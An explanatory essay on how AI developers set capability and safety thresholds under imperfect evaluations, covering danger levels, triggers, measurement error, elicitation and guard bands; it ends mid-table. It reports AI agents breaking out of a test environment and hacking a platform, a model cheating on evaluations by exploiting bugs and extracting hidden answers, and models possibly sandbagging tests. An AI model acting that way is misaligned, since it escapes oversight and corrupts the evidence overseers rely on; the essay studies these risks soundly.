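# Setting capability and safety thresholds for AI when evaluations are imperfect

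## What is a threshold in an AI safety framework, and what is it for?

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer publishes the severe risks it tracks, how it tests its models for them, and what it will do once a model reaches a stated level. Those levels are the framework's thresholds. The risks include help with biological weapons, cyberattacks on infrastructure, and AI systems that escape human control. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and a first developer piloted it that September. By 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve developers with such a policy. Part of the growth stems from a 2024 summit in Seoul, where sixteen companies promised to state at what point a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*).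 The policies began as voluntary, but lawmakers have since built on them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act among the results.

### The if-then form

Most thresholds are part of a conditional rule: if a model can do X, safeguard Y must be in place before step Z. For cyberattacks, X might be the ability to break into well-defended company networks without human guidance. Y might be a filter that blocks requests for such attacks, together with protection for the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because a thief could run the model without the filter. Z might be public release.

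If Z is release, the developer can still train the model and use it in-house under weak safeguards, where a model that can break into networks is already dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the software platform Hugging Face without any customer misusing them (Business Standard, *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails*).

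A threshold can also commit a developer to halt. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. It withdrew that pledge in February 2026.

### What a threshold can measure

A compute threshold is a limit on the amount of computation used to train a model. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) counts as posing systemic risk, and its provider must then evaluate it, report serious incidents and secure it against theft. The main advantage of this measure is that a developer can calculate it before training starts. But it doesn't show whether the finished model can break into computer systems, for example, and Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter for models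 that deserve a closer look. OpenAI deals with legal compute thresholds in a separate compliance document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, and does not rely on them in its main safety policy.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards or stop. For example, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), a model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity when, given the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, with nobody directing each step.

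A risk threshold limits the harm itself, as a combination of probability and severity. In a template from Koessler and colleagues, the likelihood that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. Other industries have set numerical limits. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. As of 2024, AI developers did not appear to have any comparable limit.

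A safety threshold is a standard for safeguards or model behaviour that the developer must show it has met before proceeding. In the cyber case, this could mean that expert testers fail to bypass the filter, or that the model, when assigned to probe one network, stays out of neighbouring ones. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before each new stage, from training to internal use to release, and lists evidence of aligned behaviour among the company's current requirements. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet these standards.

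Risk thresholds address the harm people care about, but the risk a model adds depends on who can use it and how well targets are defended, as well as on what the model can do. Suppose 200 criminal groups try to break into hospital networks each year, and 1 percent succeed without help. With a certain model's help, 3 percent succeed. If all 200 groups can use the model, the expected number of break-ins rises from two to six a year. If only 50 can use it, the number rises from two to three. The added risk is four times as large in the first case, although the model's ability is the same in both. The added risk would also change if hospitals patched their systems faster.

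A laboratory can test what a model can do, but it is much harder to establish how many groups might misuse it, what they intend and how well hospitals are defended. Estimates of risk depend on all of these, so they are uncertain too. Koessler and colleagues note that capability is easier to evaluate than risk but is only a proxy for it. They recommend that companies define risk thresholds as the principled basis, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions. A capability threshold can still be too low or too high. A developer that considers only whether harm is possible, not how likely it is, may restrict a model that few attackers could use. One that underestimates the number of capable attackers will set its threshold too high.

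### Danger level and trigger

Even a well-chosen capability threshold is written in words, while a test produces a score, so the developer has to relate the two. Suppose the developer builds a test of 100 simulated company networks, all well defended, and its existing safeguards stop being enough once a model can break into 60 of them. The danger level is then 60. Nobody observes this level directly, and it depends on who the attackers are and how good the safeguards are, so improving a safeguard such as a filter raises it. The trigger is the test result at which the developer acts. A cautious developer will set it below the danger level, say at 40, which leaves a safety margin of 20 points.

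Google DeepMind's framework includes a version of this distinction. Each critical level has an "alert threshold" slightly below it, which signals that a model may reach the critical level in the foreseeable future, possibly before the next scheduled assessment. Anthropic's first policy had a fixed sixfold buffer. The company dropped it in 2024, saying that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be.

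Even with a trigger and a danger level, the developer can make two kinds of error. Suppose a model could break into 65 of the networks but gets into only 38 on the day of the test. Its score is under the trigger, so the developer releases a model over the danger level with safeguards that are too weak, which is called a miss. A false alarm occurs when, for example, a model that could break into 50 at most scores 43, and the developer delays it and adds filters that it did not yet need.

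A miss largely harms whoever owns the networks, while a false alarm burdens the developer and its customers. When OpenAI announced stronger safeguards for its Astra model, Amelia Glaese, a vice president, conceded that they might "sometimes slow, pause, or stop legitimate work", Business Standard reported. A lower trigger means fewer misses and more false alarms. Some false alarms are by design, since even a perfectly accurate test would set one off for every model between 40 and 60.

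Chance or weak elicitation could explain why a model capable of 65 break-ins managed 38. Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability with better prompts, tools such as a network scanner, repeated attempts or further training. A determined attacker will do this, so a test that doesn't will understate what the attacker would get from the model. Anthropic at first prescribed a fixed 1 percent of compute for elicitation, but since 2024 it has asked its testers to match the efforts it expects from potential adversaries.

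Ruling out a danger is also harder than demonstrating it because test results depend on elicitation. A tester who sees a model break into 60 networks knows that it can, but a failed attempt shows only that the model failed with those prompts and tools. To rule the danger out, the tester must also argue, with enough confidence to act on the conclusion, that nobody else would get much better results.

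Sometimes a developer can show neither that a model has reached a threshold nor that it hasn't. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, then unreleased. On September 1, after further tests, it concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. A rule that requires action only once the danger is shown would have let OpenAI carry on as before during those 25 days, while a rule that requires the danger to be ruled out would have made it treat the model as dangerous already. Anthropic took the second approach in the 2024 version of its policy, which required an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold.

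### The three main frameworks in late 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has been working under version 3.4 of its policy since July 8. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, still treated that version as current in mid-November. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds:

- significant help for people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, in making and using chemical or biological weapons of catastrophic potential;
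- the ability to replace the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop novel weapons of that kind;
- AI systems with enough access, autonomy and capacity for subterfuge that sabotage with grave later consequences becomes plausible;
- automated research, which Anthropic counts as reached if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if automation plausibly drives a doubling in the pace of AI progress.

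The policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, so it contains no if-then rule for the simulated networks described above. For each threshold, Anthropic states what it plans to do itself and what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them on its own. They mostly call for a "strong argument" that some catastrophe will not become significantly more likely, whereas earlier versions of the policy listed required controls. Zinner reports that in an amended prospectus of November 10, Anthropic declared the automated-research threshold met based on what it expects from future models.

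OpenAI sets two capability levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas, including biological and chemical capabilities and cybersecurity. It describes a High model as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical model as one that could open unprecedented new ones. Under the if-then rule in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a High model needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and a Critical model also needs them during development. A model that could break into the simulated networks on its own would therefore need safeguards while still in training. OpenAI lists some other concerns, such as long-range autonomy and deliberate underperformance in tests, as research areas and sets no thresholds for them. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a new version was coming, but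 OpenAI still used the 2025 framework for its September decision on Astra.

Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* on April 17, 2026. It was still the newest edition in late September, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026). The framework's main thresholds are five "critical capability levels", at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation have one level each, and AI research has two, one for its acceleration and one for its full automation. Version 3.1 added two lower "tracked" levels. One covers weapons harm that is significant but not severe, and the other covers a model's stealth and its awareness of its own situation. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, assesses the critical and tracked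 weapons levels separately.

The two companies that do have a cyber threshold define it differently. OpenAI's Critical level depends on what the model can do with little or no human involvement. Google's depends on uplift, meaning how much more an attacker can do with the model than without any generative AI. A model that made mediocre hackers far more successful but could not complete an attack alone might therefore cross Google's threshold but not OpenAI's Critical one. A report that a model is "below threshold" means little unless the reader knows which company's threshold was used.

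### Why fix thresholds in advance

By the time test results arrive, the developer has already paid for the training run, and competitors may be about to release their own models. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies then have strong incentives to argue that whatever risk they find is acceptable. If the developer writes down a threshold beforehand, it doesn't have to decide what is acceptable under that pressure. It also has time to prepare, since a filter or security upgrade is hard to build in the week between a test and a launch.

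The second purpose of a threshold is to allow outside scrutiny. If a developer has published both the rule and the test result, an employee, a journalist or a regulator can compare them and ask why the developer released the model. Without the rule, they have only the developer's assurance that it weighed the matter carefully.

Committing in advance has drawbacks, and Anthropic's record shows why developers are reluctant to do it fully. In 2024 the company stopped using prespecified evaluations because fixed tests may miss emerging risks or prove stricter than the real danger warrants, and because its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them ahead of time. Those are fair reasons in a young science, but the flexibility weakens both purposes of a threshold. Anthropic concedes that one actor's view of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. It has also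 changed the thresholds themselves, revising the one for automated research in April and July 2026 and the one for novel weapons in May. It records such changes in a public changelog, so outsiders can at least see that a threshold has changed.

There are three reasons to doubt the score on the 100 networks, on which all of this depends. First, the score varies with luck, the choice of tasks and the quality of the elicitation, and the simulated networks may resemble real ones only loosely. Second, a model that recognises a test might underperform on purpose, which is known as sandbagging. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon has a section on this possibility. Third, the company that hopes to sell the model usually also writes the threshold, designs the test, picks the trigger and interprets the result. Koessler and colleagues warn that a limit on risk gives a company a reason to produce artificially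 low risk estimates, and a limit on capability similarly tempts it to test a little less thoroughly.

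## How far can an evaluation result be from the truth?

In the example of the 100 simulated networks, a model that could break into 65 of them broke into only 38 in the test. A gap like that can arise even if the developer tests in good faith and the model isn't underperforming on purpose. Some errors are random, so they change each time the developer repeats the test and raise the score as often as they lower it. Others are systematic and push the score in the same direction every time.

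### Sampling error

A test covers only a sample of the tasks that matter, and a model that succeeds at a task today may fail at it tomorrow. Suppose a model can break into 65 percent of all well-defended networks, and the developer tests it on 100 of them, chosen at random. If each network is an independent trial, the standard deviation of the score is √(100 × 0.65 × 0.35), or about 4.8 points, and about 95 percent of scores will fall between 56 and 74. A score of 38 would be more than five standard deviations below 65, so bad luck is very unlikely to explain it.

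Test tasks are rarely independent. If the developer built its 100 networks from ten designs, and a model that can break into one network can break into every other network of the same design, the test contains only ten independent trials. The standard deviation is then 15 points, and a score of 38 is just about plausible. The developer needs to test the model on new designs, because it would fail on the same ones again if the test were repeated.

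The best-known measure of AI capability has this problem. METR's "50% time horizon" is the length of task, in the time a human expert needs for it, at which a model should succeed half the time. It describes how difficult a task the model can manage, and says nothing about how long the model itself works. As METR (2026) explains in a post on its modelling assumptions, the suite has about 230 tasks from about 80 families, mostly in software, and each model attempts each task several times. METR then fits a curve to the results:

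p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the time horizon, and β determines how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. The estimate of h for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. Its 80% horizon was only about 70 minutes, meaning it would fail one in five tasks that take an expert that long.

To see how much the estimate depends on the choice of tasks, METR repeatedly redraws families, tasks and attempts at random from its data and recalculates the horizon each time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that 95 percent of the results for Opus 4.6 lay between 5.3 and 66 hours. The model could already do some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so the suite had little left that could show the limit of its ability. METR's own staff have warned against reading too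 much into such figures, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

Adding tasks shrinks this error if the tasks are hard enough. In January 2026, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. Then Opus 4.6 came out, and the upper end of its interval was more than five times the estimate. Testers have to keep adding hard tasks to stay as precise as models improve.

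A wide interval is a problem only when the danger level lies inside it, because otherwise both ends lead to the same decision. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a horizon of between 75 and 350 minutes and still judged the model to be a low-risk improvement on its predecessors.

Sampling error does not bias time horizons in either direction, but noise in the human completion times can. METR measured these times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. The longest listed times are more likely than others to be overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. METR calculates that correcting for this might lower a leading model's horizon by about 30 percent, although it cannot rule out any figure from 0 to 60 percent. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), points to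 a bias in the opposite direction. METR averages the times of successful human attempts only, and taking the failed ones into account raises the horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

The interval also leaves out the tester's own choices. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. It exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods that the task forbade, and in one case it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

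| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none given |

The interval in the first row contains neither of the other two estimates. It reflects random variation under one scoring rule, and adding more attempts would not make it account for the choice of rule. Counting cheats as failures underestimates a model that could have solved the task honestly. Counting them as successes may overstate the model's software skills, although finding an exploit is also a skill, and one relevant to a cyber threshold. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR without data on several of its most informative long tasks.

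METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded that the model was below OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement based instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied.

### Weak elicitation

A model's score also depends on its scaffold or harness, the software that gives it instructions and tools and manages its memory. The effect can be large. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle environments, the same model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7 percent with the benchmark's standard harness and 99.9 percent with one made for OpenAI's models, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* (2026).

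Adding 37 points to every score would be a mistake, however, because the effect of changing the system around a model varies. When METR moved its tests from one general-purpose system to another, the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 to 78 minutes, while that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164. On the enlarged task suite, the difference for o3 practically disappeared. But METR set up both systems itself, with similar aims, so we can't tell from this comparison how much a determined specialist could have added. Astra's record ARC-AGI-3 scores, by contrast, came from heavy optimisation of prompts, according to researchers cited by Live Science. A harness that suits one set of puzzles may do little for an attack on a hospital network.

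Weak elicitation nearly always makes a model look less capable than it is. Repeating the test with the same prompts and tools doesn't reduce the error, because they hold the model back in the same way each time. Trying different prompts and tools does reduce it, but each better result only raises the lower bound on what the model can do. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a serious tester chooses a harness and fixes obvious failures on a small set of practice tasks, runs the main test under time and token limits, and then checks whether the model had a large enough budget. This typically takes at least one to two weeks, while attackers who get hold of a model can spend months on it.

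The amount of elicitation an evaluation needs depends on who the attacker is. An expert's best result with a model overstates the help a beginner would get, and several risk thresholds concern beginners.

### Tests that measure something else

A test is valid if it measures what the threshold is about. Many biology tests don't. Models outperform experts on some benchmarks, but those benchmarks consist of factual questions and short tasks on a computer. Making a virus also requires keeping cells alive and working with laboratory equipment.

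Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this part directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, they gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. The participants worked alone, without protocols, on tasks that together model the construction of a virus from its genetic sequence. Seventy-seven participants, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 could use only the internet.

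The main outcome was completing the core sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI completed it (5.2 percent), as did five without (6.6 percent). With so few successes, the comparison could detect only a very large effect, so it does not show that the models were useless. Even if ten people in the AI group had succeeded, twice as many as in the other group, the difference would not have been statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, which would have required about 13 successes.

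The intermediate results were a little more favourable to the models. In cell culture, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3 percent of the others, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. They then pooled the tasks in a statistical analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimate that access to AI raises the success rate on a typical task of this kind by a factor of about 1.4 (95 percent interval 0.74 to 2.62).

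This makes a threefold increase unlikely for novices using the models of mid-2025. It doesn't rule out a doubling, no effect, or a slight hindrance. Anthropic's first weapons threshold concerns "significant" help for people with basic technical training. If a doubling counts as significant, the trial can't show that the 2025 models were below that threshold. The trial also provides little evidence about trained biologists, teams, or people with more than eight weeks.

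A larger trial would narrow the interval. By a standard power calculation, Hong and colleagues would have needed around 250 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling in completions of the core sequence. But a trial that size, three times as large as theirs, would probably have taken longer, and developers had already released stronger models by the time they published in February 2026, about half a year after the last session. Developers can run a benchmark on every new model within days or weeks. A trial is a more valid test, but it is small, expensive and out of date when the results arrive.

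Tests of AI research ability have a similar problem. In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a human about a working week. Also in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that in the company's own research work in October, its agents completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. If the working week refers to 50 percent success, like METR's usual headline figure, the benchmark suggests a time horizon about ten times as long as OpenAI's experience does.

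Part of this gap comes from METR's design choices. METR makes its tasks self-contained, scores them automatically, and compares models with a new hire who doesn't know the project. Real research requires more background knowledge and often has no clear criterion of success. Success also varied with the type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but at only 25 percent of those that involved writing code for running models at scale. In METR's update, models also had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

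Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, goes further, arguing that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. OpenAI's figures support Naam's view of current abilities. They fit less well with Witkin's view, because performance on real work also improved, though it lagged behind the benchmark. The success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled from 23 to 46 percent between March and October.

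In both biology and AI research, the benchmark made models look more capable than they were in practice. Poor validity can also make a model look less dangerous than it is. For example, a test in which the model must attack a network alone will underestimate the danger from a model that mostly helps mediocre hackers. Adding more questions of the same kind doesn't reduce either error.

### Saturated and faulty tests

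A test is saturated when the best models solve nearly all of it. The score then shows that a model has at least a certain level of ability, but not how much more it has. Two models can therefore get almost the same score even if one is far more dangerous. Repeating the test doesn't reveal the difference, and harder tasks are slow to make. METR warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had at the time.

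Faulty tests are harder to notice because the scores can look normal. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software problems that reviewers had already checked for quality. In 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of them that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4 percent of these 138 problems, and in 35.5 percent the tests were so strict that they rejected many correct solutions.

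That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16 percent of the benchmark. If nobody could solve these except by luck, a perfect programmer would score about 84 percent. A developer that saw a score of 90 percent would have to ask whether the model had guessed the details the tests required or memorized them from its training data.

SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark, was no better. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30 percent of its tasks are broken, and warns that such flaws can distort decisions under the company's Preparedness Framework. Suppose a similar fault kept 30 of the 100 simulated networks from ever registering a successful break-in. A model exactly at the danger level of 60 would then score about 42, and the fault alone would use up 18 of the 20 points of safety margin.

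Tests that are too strict lower the score, while tests that a model can cheat raise it. Testers tend to find the kind of fault they look for. OpenAI audited problems that o3 had trouble with, so it was likely to find mainly faults that lower scores. Finding faults that raise scores would require an audit of the problems that a model solves easily.

### Why more data doesn't fix a biased test

Suppose again that a model can break into 65 percent of networks, but weak elicitation lowers its score to 50 percent on average. With 100 independent networks, the 95 percent interval runs from about 40 to 60 percent. With 10,000, it runs from about 49 to 51 percent. The larger test makes the estimate more precise but leaves it about 15 points too low, and the narrower interval may make the developer more confident in it.

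The typical total error is the square root of the sum of the squared bias and the squared standard deviation. With 100 networks, that is √(15² + 5²), or 15.8 points. With 10,000 networks it is 15.0, so testing a hundred times as many removes less than one point of error. If the developer instead kept 100 networks and halved the elicitation gap, the typical error would drop to about 9 points.

A developer can address random error by running more independent tasks or by setting a margin based on the measured spread. To address systematic error, the developer has to change the test or compare it with a different kind of measurement. It can try better harnesses until the score stops rising, have engineers inspect failures and successes, or check a benchmark against a field trial. If the two measurements disagree, the size of the difference gives a rough idea of the bias, which the statistical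 interval cannot provide.

Some biased tests are still useful for measuring progress. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in METR's human task times, as large as the usual difference between people, would shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Yet the estimated doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. If all the human times are wrong by the same factor, so are all the horizons, and the growth rate from one model to the next stays the same. A developer can therefore estimate fairly well how fast its models are improving without knowing whether the latest one has passed a fixed danger level.

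## Where should the trigger be set when the measurement is noisy?

To set a trigger, a developer has to decide where the danger level lies and how large the safety margin below it should be. The danger level depends on attackers, potential victims and how much harm society will accept. The margin depends on the quality of the test and the consequences of mistakes.

It helps to decide what score counts as dangerous separately from how far below it to set the trigger. Suppose the developer with the 100 simulated networks lowers its danger level from 60 to 50 to be safe, then sets the trigger 20 points below that. It has allowed for the same uncertainty twice. An outsider who sees only the trigger of 30 can't tell whether the developer fears unusually skilled attackers or distrusts its own test.

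### From a risk threshold to a danger level

Koessler and colleagues describe three steps. The developer or a regulator defines a risk threshold, builds a risk model that traces the paths from a model's capabilities to harm, and then looks for the capability at which the estimated risk exceeds the threshold. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use a simple formula for the risk model. For each type of attack,

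expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

The risk that AI adds is the expected harm with the model minus the expected harm without it, summed over all types of attack.

In the example of the 200 criminal groups, 1 percent break into a hospital network each year without AI. If each break-in costs $10 million, the expected harm is $20 million a year. Suppose a regulator decides that a model may add at most $40 million a year. That amounts to four more break-ins, so the success rate may rise from 1 to 3 percent. Suppose also that studies of real attacks show the success rate rising by one percentage point for every 30 simulated networks a model can break into in the test. A model then reaches the regulator's limit at 60 networks, which is the danger level.

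The result is sensitive to every input. With 400 attempts a year, the danger level would be 30. If a break-in cost only $5 million, a model would have to break into 120 networks to reach the limit, but the test has only 100, so it could never show that a model had reached the limit.

The danger level also depends on how the developer releases the model. Anterola and colleagues multiply the added harm by an exposure factor. The factor is 1 for access through a public interface and lower for restricted access. It can be higher for published weights, since anyone can copy the model and remove its safeguards. The same model can therefore be over the danger level if its weights are published and under it if access is restricted.

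### Why the estimates are disputed

Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime causes about $500 billion of damage a year worldwide, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. As a lower bound, they use the $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI in 2024, about a thirtieth of their estimate. They chose the success rates, attack volumes and exposure factors themselves, as illustrations. Biological weapons are a harder case than cybercrime, and they found the evidence there too thin to support any number.

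Small errors can also compound into large ones. An attack usually has several stages that must all succeed, so Anterola and colleagues multiply the chances of success at each stage. With four stages at 32 percent each, about 1 percent of attacks succeed. If AI raises each stage to 42 percent, about 3 percent do. A gain of ten percentage points per stage might look modest in a test report, but it triples the number of successful attacks. For the same reason, an analyst who overestimates the chance of success at each stage by a tenth overestimates the overall success rate by almost half.

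Nobody has all the information needed to settle these numbers. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments have the intelligence on attackers and on society's weak points. There are few past incidents, so most estimates rely on modelling and expert judgement.

Even with perfect estimates, people would disagree about how much risk to accept. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of other industries in which the accepted yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. Some regulators are especially averse to large accidents. Under a Dutch nuclear rule, an accident with ten times as many deaths must be a hundred times less likely. For AI, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) notes that no criteria are widely agreed for when a risk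 becomes intolerable. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, but they don't set an acceptable probability for such an event.

A model's added risk also depends on the baseline. A developer can measure it against a world without AI or against one in which competitors already offer similar models. The added risk looks much smaller against the second baseline, and Koessler and colleagues worry that each company might then behave recklessly because it expects the others to. The baseline also changes over time. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind expects capability thresholds to change as society adapts to more capable AI.

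*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) concludes that estimates for rare catastrophes may yield a broad range instead of a clear line. It still argues for setting "good, not perfect" thresholds now and erring on the side of safety. Publishing the calculation is useful even if the result is a range, because critics can then challenge inputs such as the number of attempts or the cost of a break-in, which is hard to do if a company publishes only the final threshold.

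### The cost-ratio rule

Once there is a danger level, the developer needs a rule for acting under uncertainty. Let p be the probability, given all the evidence, that the model is over the danger level. Suppose a false alarm costs 1 unit and a miss costs k units. If the developer acts, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is 1 − p. If it doesn't act, the expected cost is k × p. Acting is the cheaper choice when

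k × p > 1 − p, or p > 1/(1 + k)

If a miss does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, the developer should act once p, the probability that the model is over the danger level, exceeds 1/21, or about 4.8 percent. Suppose 21 models each have a 1 in 21 chance of being over that level. Acting on all of them causes 20 false alarms on average and prevents one miss, which would have done as much harm as the 20 false alarms combined. At any higher probability, acting prevents more harm than it causes.

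The rule applies to any choice between two actions when one error is worse than the other. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) uses it to decide whether a donated kidney should stay in the normal order of allocation. In its main analysis, wrongly keeping a kidney in that order is treated as twice as bad as wrongly taking it out, so the kidney stays only if the chance that it belongs there is at least two thirds. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the rule to the release of AI models, stating that if a miss is 100 times as bad as a delay, a developer should release a model only if the odds that it is dangerous are at most 1 to 100.

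Using a constant k is a simplification, because it counts a model that can break into 61 networks as fully dangerous and one that can break into 59 as harmless, when the real harm rises gradually. The rule still captures the main point that a developer should often act even when a model is probably safe.

### From a probability to a test score

A test produces a score, so the developer has to convert the 4.8 percent into points. Assume that the error of the test follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s. Assume also a flat prior, meaning that before the test the developer considered every level of ability equally plausible. After the test, the model's true level then follows a normal distribution around the score. In a normal distribution, 4.8 percent of the probability lies more than 1.67 standard deviations above the centre. The trigger is therefore

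trigger = danger level − 1.67 × s

With 100 independent networks, s is about 5 points, and the trigger is 60 − 8.3, or about 52. If the 100 networks come from only ten designs, s is about 15, and the trigger drops to 35.

The same calculation works for time horizons. METR's standard estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5 to 40 hours. Horizons grow by doubling, so the error is best measured in doublings, and this interval spans three. A 95 percent interval is 3.92 standard deviations wide, so s is about 0.77 doublings. The margin is 1.67 × 0.77, or about 1.28 doublings, which means dividing the danger level by about 2.4 to get the trigger. If the danger level were 40 hours, the trigger would be about 16.5 hours.

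The 40-hour danger level and the k of 20 are made up for illustration. The interval is lopsided when counted in doublings, because the estimate of 11.3 hours is closer to the lower end (5 hours) than to the upper end (40 hours). The estimate is therefore more uncertain upwards than downwards. Calculating s from the upper part alone, which is the part that matters for a miss, gives about 0.93 doublings and a trigger of about 13.6 hours.

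GPT-5.6 Sol would have been under both triggers at 11.3 hours, but far over both at 71 hours, METR's estimate without the cheating attempts. The developer has to include uncertainty about the scoring rule in s, even if it can only guess how large that uncertainty is.

### Guard bands

Metrology, the science of measurement, has standard rules for this problem. A factory, for example, may have to show that a part is within its permitted size with slightly inaccurate instruments. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), distinguishes the tolerance limit, which the true value must not exceed, from the acceptance limit, which the measured value must not exceed. It calls the gap between them a guard band. For AI, these three terms correspond to the danger level, the trigger and the safety margin. The same text appears as ISO/IEC's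 *Role of measurement uncertainty in conformity assessment*. UKAS's *LAB 48 Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023) works through examples of the guide's rules for British laboratories.

Without a guard band, an inspector accepts every item whose measured value is within the limit. That decision is wrong about half the time for an item measured right at the limit. ISO 14253-1, a common industrial standard, sets a default guard band of two standard deviations, which keeps the probability of accepting a bad item to at most 2.3 percent. By the cost-ratio rule, that guard band makes sense if accepting a bad item costs about 43 times as much as rejecting a good one.

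A guard band can also lie on the other side of the limit. OIML gives the example of a police radar with a standard deviation of 2 percent. If the police want to be 99.9 percent sure that a driver broke a limit of 100 km/h, they should ticket only drivers measured at about 107 km/h or more. The rule implies that a false alarm, in which an innocent driver is fined, is about 1,000 times as bad as letting a speeding driver go.

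AI evaluations don't fully meet the conditions for these methods. OIML assumes that the quantity has an essentially unique true value and that testers have corrected for all significant systematic errors they know of. A dangerous capability is harder to define than the diameter of a bolt, and nobody knows exactly how much weak elicitation lowers a score. Guard bands are a sound way for AI developers to reason about margins, but copying a factory's margin of two standard deviations would give them false confidence.

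### What moves the trigger

The table shows triggers for the danger levels used above, 60 networks and 40 hours, with a flat prior.

| Cost of a miss (k) | Act if probability exceeds | Networks, s = 5 | Networks, s = 15 | Time horizon, s = 0.77 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60 | 60 | 40 hours |
| 5 | 16.7% | 55 | 45 | 24 hours |
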